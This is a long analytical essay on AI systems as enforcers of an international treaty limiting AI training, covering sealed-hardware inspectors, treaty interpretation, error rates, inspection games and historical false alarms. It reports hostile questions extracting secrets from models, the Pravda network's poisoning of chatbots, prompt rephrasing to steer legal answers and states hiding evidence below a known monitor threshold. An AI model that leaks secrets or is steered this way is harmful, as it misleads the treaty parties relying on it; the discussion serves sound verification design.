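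The verdict also has to be correct. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that is now well out of date, to check whether any two connected points in a coloured network shared a colour. On 1,000 random networks, the model was right only 35% of the time, although it was better at writing a program to do the check. An enforcer could likewise use ordinary software to add up FLOP, and use AI for messages and code that need interpretation.

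### A working prototype

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built and tested a system that runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware signs a record of which model ran, what it received and what it produced, and the parties can check that record.

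Even on a sealed computer, the model can still reveal a secret in its answer. Duddu and He therefore trained the model to resist questions designed to extract secrets. A second model checks each answer and rewrites any that reveal one.

Researchers tested three language models on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private collections had in common, and searching a private database.

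- The full system scored between 0.62 and 0.80 on F1, a measure of how closely the answers match the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the protections against leaks, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.81.
- Hostile questions extracted secrets from the unprotected models in 49–100% of cases, and from the full system in 0–4%.
- A model took 2–3 seconds to answer a question about a document. Checking the answer for leaks added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it added another 29.4. Creating the signed records added less than 0.2% to the running time.

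A low leakage rate can still be dangerous if a rival can keep asking questions. If each hostile question had an independent 2% chance of extracting a secret, a hundred questions would have an 87% chance of extracting at least one. The true rate may also be higher than the measured one, because the test counted only secrets an automatic tool identified beforehand. However, the tested models answered in free text, and a system limited to YES or NO would reveal much less per answer.

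Large archives are another difficulty. The prototype reads every record for every search, because a host that could observe which records the model opened might work out what the inspectors suspected. Duddu and He consider this impractical beyond about 100,000 records, and a large AI company's logs could easily exceed that.

The tests used small models and public text, so they do not show how well the system would judge compliance with a treaty. The parties would also have to trust the hardware manufacturers, such as Intel and Nvidia. Both are American, which would be a serious obstacle for China. Duddu and He left out attacks that infer secrets from signs such as a computer's power use. A government with the machine in its own data centre would be well placed to try such an attack.

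### What still requires physical access

A signed record can prove that a particular model examined a particular file, but not that the file is true. If a state supplied genuine logs from one data centre and carried out a forbidden run in another, even a perfect AI inspector would find nothing wrong with the logs. An enforcer is only as good as its inputs, and some of them still depend on people at the site:

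- Inspectors need to bring a radiation detector close to an object to tell whether it is a nuclear warhead or a decoy.
- Somebody has to make the first count of the chips, install the sensors and check later that nobody has tampered with them.
- If a state says that a storage site is empty, inspectors may have to go inside to confirm it.

Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

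Past treaties suggest that an international enforcer would combine visits with extensive remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and did not measure how well remote monitoring worked. Institutions also tend to serve treaties with many members, whose members could not easily send inspectors to one another.

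The treaties with the strongest verification gave inspectors deep access. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. START I and its successor New START scored highest, at 59 and 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed inspection system, scored 19. The researchers attribute the high scores largely to politics, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. They expect similarly deep access to be much harder to obtain for AI.

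Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for an AI treaty, with on-site inspections to follow up anomalies, some of which would trigger an inspection automatically. Existing treaties often rely on one state to accuse another, and governments have been unwilling to do so when the suspect has a powerful protector. An AI enforcer could request an inspection without waiting for an accusation, but the host state could still refuse entry. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation, so the enforcer could find the state in violation without knowing what was inside the site.

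## Turning treaty text into rules a machine can apply

Evidence can establish what a party did, but the enforcer also has to work out whether the treaty forbade it. Treaties are often vague because negotiators run out of time, small delegations cannot check every clause, and nobody can foresee every case. Some of the vagueness is deliberate. When two governments cannot agree on what a rule should forbid, they may choose a phrase that each can interpret in its own way, so they can sign the agreement and postpone the argument.

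Governments can live with an ambiguous treaty phrase for years. Diplomats have to agree on its meaning only when a dispute arises, and even then they can let the matter drop. An AI enforcer that checks thousands of research projects has to classify each one as allowed or prohibited. Its decisions would settle a question the negotiators left open, and the engineers who wrote its instructions might have settled it without noticing.

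### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, often with a number, while a standard leaves a judgement to whoever applies it. The example treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is a rule. Its first article also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which is a standard.

Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits prevent disputes over wording. One of their precedents is a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a treaty with a numerical limit must still define how to count. Suppose a state trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers that the draft uses as its unit. If each operation counted as half, the total would be 0.75 × 10²⁴, which is within the limit. The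 draft closes this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

A numerical limit can also fail to serve the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. A state might therefore stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. A standard can cover schemes that nobody foresaw, but the parties cannot be sure in advance what it forbids. The draft avoids one difficult judgement about intent with a rule that presumes anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

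Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest in *Treaty-Following AI* that states could write much more detailed treaties for AI systems, which can search long documents quickly. A treaty could set separate obligations for individual military bases or data centres and include answers to likely loopholes. But governments often leave out details because they disagree about them, and a longer text has more clauses that can contradict each other.

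### The Vienna Convention rules

International law already has a method for reading treaties. Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out customary rules that apply even to states outside the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although the State Department has repeatedly described it as a statement of existing law. An interpreter proceeds roughly as follows:

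1. Read the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose (Article 31(1)).
2. For the context, look at the whole text, including its preamble and annexes, and at related documents that the parties agreed or accepted when they concluded the treaty (Article 31(2)).
3. Take account of later agreements about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows the parties agree on it, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them (Article 31(3)).
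4. Give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one (Article 31(4)).
5. Consult the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty. These can confirm the result, or settle the meaning if the earlier steps leave it ambiguous or lead to something manifestly absurd or unreasonable (Article 32).

The first four steps form a single exercise, so the ordinary meaning of a word does not automatically override the treaty's purpose. Under the principle of effectiveness, interpreters should also choose a reading that lets the treaty achieve its purpose over one that does not.

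### How an AI system would apply them

The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so it does not exclude AI systems. One objection is that a machine cannot act in good faith. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that this might make the rules harder for an AI agent to apply, but would not disqualify it. However, they are writing about agents that read a treaty to guide their own behaviour, and they accept that an agent's reading would not bind anyone else. An AI judge's reading would have to bind the parties, so they would need to give it that authority in the treaty.

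An AI system would need different material for each step. To apply the treaty's purpose, it would need a text that gives the reasons for the limits as well as the limits. To follow later agreements, it would need retraining or access to an up-to-date database. Negotiating records are often scattered across conference archives, and those for almost all agreements sponsored by the Council of Europe are closed. The parties to a new treaty could avoid this problem by keeping one authoritative digital record from the start.

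Evidence of later practice would be easier to fake. In 2025 researchers found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence the language models that learn from them. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A state could use the same method to misrepresent how the parties had applied a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely only on authenticated records.

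The best reading of a clause, which a neutral judge would look for, can differ from a defensible one, which a government's lawyer would choose because it favours the client. States would probably want their own treaty-following agents to interpret clauses as a lawyer would, but an enforcer would have to interpret them as a judge would. A government's agent could therefore approve in good faith a project that the enforcer later found to be a violation.

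The alternative is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty, which Article 31(4) helps make possible. The parties could define technical terms that have no settled meaning, such as an AI system's "self-replication". They could also specify that "later practice" mainly means the conduct of other treaty-following agents. That would help the agents converge on one reading and make fake news reports less useful, though the agents could also converge on a shared mistake. Maas and Olasunkanmi would add a human tribunal whose rulings would bind the agents. However, the tribunal might gradually depart from what the parties intended, and the parties might then withdraw.

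### Ten small models combined into one

Suppose a state trains ten models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, just below the example treaty's limit, and then combines them. It could average their weights to make a single model, or keep them separate and send each question to the model that answers it best. American and Chinese inspectors approved each training run, but together the runs used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the limit. The enforcer has to decide whether the state broke the treaty.

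- **A literal reading probably permits it.** The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which include its weights. Each run stayed below the limit, averaging the weights takes very little computation, and sending questions to different models changes no weights at all. If the state went on to train the combined model, the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training would apply. Even the literal reading leaves some doubt, because the definition also includes large searches for the best training settings, which can involve many trial runs.
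- **A purpose-based reading probably forbids it**, at least if the combination is much more capable than its parts. The treaty is meant to stop AI capabilities from advancing, and a limit that a state could escape by dividing its work into ten would not do much to stop them. But the state has a reasonable reply. The draft expressly forbids breaking up clusters of chips to avoid monitoring, and its article on training has no equivalent, so perhaps the drafters meant to treat runs separately. The ten models might also be specialists, such as translators of different languages, that are no more dangerous together. The enforcer would have to test the combined system.
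- **The parties' later practice could support either answer.** If both governments had knowingly approved similar combinations for two years, the state could rely on that. If both had always added up the totals, it could not. If the United States added them up and China did not, their practice would show no agreement and would not help. When the treaty first took effect, there would be no practice to consult.

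The parties could add a rule that totals all the training that goes into one system, but they would then have to define "one system". Otherwise a company that offered ten unrelated models through the same website might be in violation.

### Research that advances toward superintelligence

The research ban contains fewer numbers for the enforcer to apply. It covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed. It permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, that does not advance general abilities. If a drug-discovery laboratory found a method that cut the computation needed to train its model by 30%, and the method would work just as well for a general-purpose model, the enforcer would have to decide whether the ban covered it.

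The laboratory has a good case on a literal reading, because it was improving a specialised model and a 30% reduction in computation is hardly dramatic. But five such improvements would together cut computation by 83%, so a run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what previously took about 6 × 10²⁴. An enforcer that considered the treaty's purpose would have to look at the improvements together, even if five different laboratories had made them.

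Later practice would come largely from the draft's Research Controls division, where each party has a representative. The division classifies restricted research as either controlled, meaning it can continue under monitoring, or banned. If it had already allowed four laboratories to make improvements of this size, a fifth would reasonably expect the same treatment. An AI enforcer that suddenly began counting the improvements together might seem unfair, even if it was right about the danger.

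The related draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses broader language. It restricts any improvement to the methods used to create the most advanced models if the improvement would make AI more capable or more efficient. An enforcer could treat that wording almost as a rule. It would cover the 30% saving if the method counted as one of those used for advanced models, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless routine engineering.

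### How consistently language models read legal texts

An enforcer should at least give the same answer when it receives the same case twice. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. Each question gave the facts and the arguments of two parties, then asked which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes changed their answer when given the same question several times, even with the randomness setting at zero.

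Running the model several times on the same case could reduce this problem. If a model found a violation in 80% of its attempts, a single attempt would clear the party one time in five, while a majority of eleven independent attempts would find a violation about 99% of the time. This makes the answer more consistent without making it more correct, since the majority would be wrong almost every time if the model is usually wrong about the case.

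*Treaty-Following AI* discusses work by legal scholars who warn that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's reading of a law, so a user can keep rephrasing the question until the model gives the desired answer. In a treaty dispute, both governments would have a strong reason to test their submissions this way on a copy of the enforcer or a similar model.

Consistent answers are not enough if the model misunderstands ordinary language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to questions about the ordinary meaning of legal texts with people's answers to similar questions. The correlation was moderate at best, which the researchers considered too weak for court use. This is relevant to treaties because the Vienna Convention method starts with ordinary meaning, although an interpreter also has to consider context, purpose and practice.

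*The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) addresses the related task of predicting how ordinary people judge whether conduct is reasonable. An AI enforcer might instead try to predict how a tribunal chosen by the parties would rule. That would be more useful for a phrase such as "materially advance", because most people have no settled view of what the phrase means in AI research.

Models may also approach a case differently from human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal did not. This is closer to a formalist approach, which follows legal rules strictly, than to a realist one, which also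 responds to fairness and sympathy. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, uses these terms.

An enforcer that ignored appeals for sympathy would be harder to manipulate, but if it applied rules strictly, it might also accept the ten combined models because no single run exceeded the limit. In a separate comparison with human judges, GPT followed the law consistently, while the judges followed it more often when it was a rule than when it was a standard. The judges' difference between rules and standards was not statistically significant, and the questions were technical, so the result may not extend to a standard as open as "materially advance".

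The models named in these studies are from 2024. Current models are much more capable and may also be more stable, but better general performance does not establish that. None of the experiments was designed to test the full Vienna Convention method, so a government considering an AI judge would need new tests on treaty disputes.

### When one party gains from delay

A party can benefit from an unclear treaty by keeping the argument going. The example treaty gives a party five days to answer an inquiry. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, 17 times the training limit.

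It matters a lot whether a party may proceed while it waits for a decision. Under the example treaty, either founding government can hold up the other's larger training runs by having its inspectors withhold approval. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a training run is approved by default if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, which favours the state that wants to train. But the agency can extend the review as often as it likes, though the state can appeal against excessive delays.

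One remedy is to attach test cases to the treaty, with the answers already agreed. The ten combined models could be one of them. Maas and Olasunkanmi similarly suggest that the tribunal rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arise. Before the enforcer started work, both governments could check that it gave the agreed answers, even when they reworded the questions. They would also need cases it had never seen, to check that it had not just memorised the answers. A party would have little to gain from disputing a case that the treaty had already settled, but it could still stall during the original negotiations, or later design a project that fell between two agreed cases.

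The enforcer could instead refer unclear cases to people. It might treat a case as unclear if its answers varied across a hundred rewordings of the question, but a party that wanted delay could then write a confusing submission on purpose. Referral to the parties would be especially weak under the example treaty, where a founder suspected of a violation could block the Executive Council's decision. A court with a deadline would be harder to block if the parties could not stop it from sitting. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals.

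A treaty could suspend the disputed project during the referral. The suspected party would then lose its reason to delay, but its rival could refer harmless projects to stop them. A short suspension that ended automatically would reduce what either side could gain, although a dangerous project could resume if the court missed its deadline.

Certifying the enforcer's instructions would guard against someone secretly changing how the enforcer reads the treaty. Both governments would approve the exact treaty text, instructions and model, and keep a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. They could then re-run a disputed case on the approved version, although Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results show that even an unchanged model may give a different answer. If every correction needs both governments' approval, however, a government that benefits from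 a loophole can delay closing it by withholding approval.

Scheduled revision has a similar weakness if the old rule stays in force until everyone agrees on a new one, because a state that wanted looser limits would only have to block agreement on a stricter number. *A Tentative Draft* provides for a review conference every three years. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years would produce the same ability as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

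Both drafts let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Under the example treaty, the United States or China could veto approval and let the change lapse. Under the related draft, a majority of a 15-member council can approve it, so no single state could block the change, but a great power could be outvoted.

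The parties could avoid this problem by making the limit fall by two-thirds each year unless they all agreed to keep it. Stalling would then benefit states that wanted stricter limits, not those that wanted looser ones. That may be safer for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because a failure to agree would leave the limit too low instead of too high.

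## False alarms and wrongful findings

Even when both governments agree on what a treaty forbids, the enforcer can get the facts wrong and accuse a party that complied or clear one that cheated. How often its accusations are wrong depends largely on the false alarm rate (the share of compliant cases it flags) and the base rate (the share of monitored cases that involve a violation).

### Why most alarms can be false

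Suppose an enforcer checks 10,000 sites a month, and 1 in 1,000 is breaking the treaty. The enforcer flags 95% of the sites in violation and only 1% of the compliant ones.

- Ten sites are in violation, and on average the enforcer flags 9.5 of them.
- The other 9,990 sites comply, and it wrongly flags about 100 of them.
- Of roughly 109 alarms, 9.5 are real, or about 9%.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, leads to the same answer:

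P(violation | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

Although the enforcer classifies 99% of sites correctly, 91% of the sites it flags are compliant, because compliant sites are so much more common than violating ones. An alarm still justifies a closer look, since it raises the chance of a violation from 0.1% to 9%. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about nine of every ten alarms it confirmed would be real. But if both checks rely on the same faulty power meter, they will make the same mistake.

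If 1 site in 10 were in violation, 91% of alarms would be real. An enforcer that assumed a higher base rate for a state with a record of cheating would therefore need less evidence to find against it. Its findings might be more accurate, but it would no longer apply the same test to every state. The parties would have to decide in the treaty whether past conduct counts.

The enforcer could also raise its threshold to flag only the most suspicious sites. The table assumes that each site gets a suspicion score and that the scores of compliant and violating sites follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

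| False alarm rate | Violations detected | Real alarms a month | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | Violations missed a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 6.0 | 1 | 86% | 4.0 |
| 0.001% | 38% | 3.8 | 0.1 | 97% | 6.2 |

At the strictest setting, the enforcer would wrongly accuse a site about once in ten months, but it would miss six violations out of ten. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that nuclear inspectors have missed serious violations too. An older International Atomic Energy Agency system concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The strongest nuclear systems that Baker reviewed have had no known major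 failures, although they faced few known attempts at serious cheating.

All the error rates above are invented, since nobody has measured them for an AI treaty. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will be hard to tell what chips are doing from their power use alone if a state is trying to deceive the monitor. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, testers would have to run about 30,000 compliant cases without a false alarm.

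### How the threshold affects cheating

A treaty monitor can change how many states cheat, unlike a doctor, whose choice of test does not change how many patients have a disease. Game theorists study the monitor's effect with inspection games, in which an inspector chooses how to check and the inspected state chooses whether to comply.

In the simplest version that Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes, there are no false alarms. A state gets 0 if it complies, gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if the inspector catches it. If β is the chance that the inspector misses a violation, the state complies when

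β < b / (b + d)

An inspector that detects 95% of violations can deter a state that would gain up to 19 times the penalty by cheating, but at 60% detection that limit falls to 1.5 times. Raising the threshold for a finding of violation protects innocent states from false accusations, but it also lowers the detection rate and so makes cheating more attractive. If secretly building superintelligence were worth 100 times the penalty, the inspector would have to detect more than 99% of attempts to deter it.

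False alarms impose costs on both sides, and Avenhaus and Canty write in *Inspector Leadership* (2009) that both players clearly want to avoid them. They also make the game less stable. Suppose the inspector has a fixed false alarm rate and knows that the state will comply. Any inspection could then produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stop inspecting. But if it stopped, the state would cheat. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the inspector sometimes inspects and the state sometimes cheats. The probability that the state cheats is

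1 / (1 + (v/e) × (1 − β)/α)

Here α is the false alarm rate, v is the inspector's benefit from catching a violation instead of missing it, and e is the inspector's loss from a false alarm. With a 95% detection rate, a 1% false alarm rate and v ten times e, the state cheats about once in 950 cases, close to the base rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed above.

In this equilibrium, a more accurate inspector's alarms would be no more believable, because the inspector would deter more violations and leave fewer to find. The share of alarms that are real is e / (e + v), or 1 in 11 in this example, whatever the error rates are. A heavier penalty wouldn't reduce cheating, because the inspector would respond by inspecting less often.

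Avenhaus then changes the rules so that the inspector always inspects, chooses its false alarm rate and credibly announces it in advance. Accepting a higher rate lets the inspector set a lower threshold for raising an alarm, which catches more violations. If the inspector picks the lowest rate at which the state has nothing to gain from cheating, compliance becomes an equilibrium. The inspector then has to keep responding to alarms even though it expects every one of them to be false.

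An AI enforcer might be well suited to judging violations against a fixed threshold, because both governments could approve the threshold and check that nobody had changed it. Human officials might become careless after years of false alarms, or lower their standards under political pressure. But a state that knows the exact threshold also knows how much evidence it must hide to avoid being flagged. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspected party's ability to manipulate the data as a central part of the problem. The parties could publish the enforcer's error rates and keep the details of some tests secret, although each would then want to know that the secret tests were fair.

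### Why punishments need to end

A treaty can also collapse because the parties react too strongly to unclear evidence. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce, so if the price falls, the firms can't tell whether someone cheated or customers bought less.

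In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all abandon the production limits for a fixed period, which reduces everyone's profits, and then return to the agreement. The threat deters all cheating, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but must still carry out the punishment. If they ignored low prices, each firm could profit by producing more, and the agreement would collapse.

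In an example from Green and Porter, a cartel whose members all keep to the agreement still has a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a price war that lasts ten weeks. It would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of its time fighting one. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s. If the punishment were permanent, the same weekly risk would end about 73% of such agreements within a year, even though nobody had cheated.

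The punishment still has to be long enough to deter. Suppose cheating for a week gains a state 3 and raises the chance of an alarm by 50 percentage points, and the state loses 1 for each week of suspended cooperation. A five-week suspension adds an expected loss of about 2.5, so the state comes out ahead by cheating. A ten-week suspension adds about 5, so it doesn't. Green and Porter also cite a result that firms can do best by accepting lower profits in normal times to reduce the punishment they need. States could similarly agree on a slightly looser limit, which they would be less tempted to break.

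Experiments give some support to forgiveness. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated game in which players' intended moves were sometimes changed by accident. Where cooperation could be sustained, successful strategies did not retaliate after the first apparent betrayal, and many returned to cooperation after a punishment. FORRT's replication database records one successful replication of the study. However, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, which tested the cartel theory in a laboratory, found that permanent price wars described players' behaviour better than temporary ones. People may not forgive as readily as the theory recommends, which is a reason to specify in the treaty when a punishment ends.

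The firms in the cartel had no means of identifying a cheater, but a treaty's enforcer could investigate an alarm and clear an innocent party before anyone suffered a penalty. The cartel model also assumes that the game continues after a betrayal, which may not hold if one undetected training run could give a state a decisive advantage. The enforcer could therefore be patient about a missing log, but not about signs of a run at ten times the limit. In that case, a short pause and an immediate inspection would limit the danger without treating the accusation as proven.

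### Three warnings and how governments handled them

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings, took no action because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). He also doubted the satellites, which had entered service that year, and ground radar showed nothing unusual (Physics Today, *Nuclear false alarm*).

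Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over a missile base in Montana when the sun, the base and the satellite happened to be in line. If their reconstruction is right, the five reported launches had a single cause and were not independent evidence of an attack. A program that treated them as independent would have calculated a higher probability of attack with each one.

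The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so sunlight could not blind both at once. But Petrov believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting the system's flaws. An official who expects similar treatment may hesitate to overrule an AI enforcer, even with good reason.

A case from 1997 shows how an accusation can outlast the evidence for it. On 16 August, instruments detected a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic nuclear test site. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts at first told senior officials it was a nuclear explosion. American officials asked whether Russia had broken its pledge not to test. Russia denied doing so and demanded an apology.

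Norwegian seismologists quickly placed the event, which occurred under the floor of the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site (Ringdal 1997). The US government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). On 4 November the CIA reported that an outside panel had concluded the event was almost certainly not nuclear and was unconnected to activity at the test site. The panel could not say with certainty whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, though the Federation of American Scientists described a strong consensus among seismologists that it was a small earthquake.

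The suspicion had some basis. The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had conducted weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in the same period, so two unrelated events seemed to support each other. Data from an important seismic station in Norway were also missing. But *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in *Nature*, judged that the monitoring technology had worked very well and that US agencies could have done better. Some officials and scientists quoted in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* attributed the delay partly to distrust of Russia and partly to reluctance to admit a mistake. An AI enforcer would have no career to protect, but the people who built or approved it would, so they might also be reluctant to admit its mistakes.

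In the third case, nobody has settled whether the alarm was false. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, designed to spot nuclear tests, detected a double flash of light like that produced by a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The flash came from over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) traces the dispute through declassified documents. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. A White House panel later concluded that a nuclear explosion was probably not the source, and suggested that sunlight had reflected off a small meteoroid or piece of debris near the satellite.

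There were good reasons to doubt that the flash was a nuclear test: aircraft found no radioactive fallout, the flash had unusual features, and the satellite was more than two years past its intended lifetime. But the government also had reasons to prefer a harmless explanation. Israel was a leading suspect, possibly with South African help, and President Jimmy Carter had just negotiated the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt. A senior defence intelligence official called the White House report a "whitewash", citing underwater sound recordings that pointed to a nuclear test.

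Later research has strengthened the case for a nuclear test. Wright and De Geer found a meteoroid collision much less likely than people had assumed. De Geer and Wright (2018) then argued in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, from radioactive traces and underwater sound, that a small nuclear test was a plausible explanation. Burr and Cohen also favour that explanation but describe the debate as somewhat inconclusive. An enforcer that had to answer yes or no in 1979 would have claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed. A treaty could let the enforcer report that a case is unresolved, keep the data and reopen the case when new evidence appears.

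### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to recover welfare it believed it had overpaid, turning automated results into demands without adequate review. Software compared a person's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported every two weeks. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply records explaining the difference, the scheme could spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculate a debt.

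This method fails for anyone whose income changes. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 every two weeks for half a year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 every two weeks, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each two-week period when she was out of work.

The government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. People had to find old payslips to disprove debts that officials had never properly established. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but each ruling applied only to its own case, and the scheme continued. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and it later repaid the money. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

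Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not advanced AI. Its error was systematic, unlike the random false alarms in the calculation above, so rechecking the same data with the same method would have produced the same debt. An AI enforcer could make a similar mistake. For example, it could overestimate the size of a training run by assuming that every chip in a data centre ran at full speed. If a tribunal found that error in one case, the enforcer would need to stop using the method and review every earlier finding that relied on it.

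The comparison has limits, because a great power can defend itself much better than a welfare recipient can. It can hire experts, refuse to pay or leave the treaty. A wrongful finding may therefore do less harm to the accused state and more to the agreement.

### What a fair procedure needs

A government is more likely to accept an unwelcome finding if it accepted the procedure beforehand. For an AI enforcer, the treaty would need to provide at least five things:

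- **A stated standard of proof.** The standard can vary with the consequence. If a needless inspection costs 1 and a missed violation costs 20, an inspection is worthwhile once the chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The 9% alarm is enough for that. If a wrongful penalty does nine times as much harm as wrongly withholding one, the enforcer should be at least 90% sure before it issues a finding that triggers a penalty. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against a state.
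- **Notice.** The enforcer should tell the party which site, dates and treaty clause are in question, before it issues a finding. It should also keep the accusation confidential at this stage. The suspicion about Novaya Zemlya reached a newspaper 12 days after the tremor, while experts were still studying it.
- **A right to reply.** The party needs time to explain, and someone with the power to change the result has to consider the explanation. The enforcer should carry the burden of proof, unlike in Robodebt, although the treaty can still penalise a party that refuses an inspection it had agreed to accept.
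- **Access to the evidence.** The party's experts should be able to examine the sensor data, the enforcer's known error rates and the version of the software that produced the alarm. They may find the equivalent of sunlight on clouds.
- **Compensation.** Closing a data centre with 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost $144 million if an hour of computing on each chip were worth $2. A shared fund could repay a party that the enforcer had wrongly shut down. In the inspection game, this would also make compliance more attractive, because a compliant state would lose less from false alarms.

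These protections take time, so a pause, like the one suggested for disputes over wording, might begin on weaker evidence. The accused party would receive compensation if the suspicion proved wrong, and would face no penalty until it had replied.

### Replying to a secret verdict

An AI inspector that releases only YES or NO protects secrets, but it also withholds most of what an accused party would need for its defence. Suppose it examines a company's records and answers YES when asked whether any training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector might have found a forbidden run, counted one run twice or mistaken a weather simulation for AI training. The company's government has the records but doesn't know which of them led to the answer, so it would have to defend every job they list.

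The inspector could give the accused government a fuller explanation than it gives the rival. This would reveal few new secrets if the evidence came from the accused government's own records. But it would show which clues the inspector had noticed, and a cheating government could learn to remove them. The problem is worse if the evidence came from the rival's spies, since even a short description might expose a source.

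British courts have faced a similar conflict in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, can examine secret evidence on behalf of the accused but generally cannot discuss it with them. The advocate can challenge weak reasoning but may not know that the accused has an innocent explanation. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that detainees must be given enough information about the allegations to instruct the advocate effectively.

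A treaty could use a small panel of experts in a similar way. Both governments would approve the experts, who would work in a sealed facility and see the records and the inspector's reasoning. However, more people would see the secrets.

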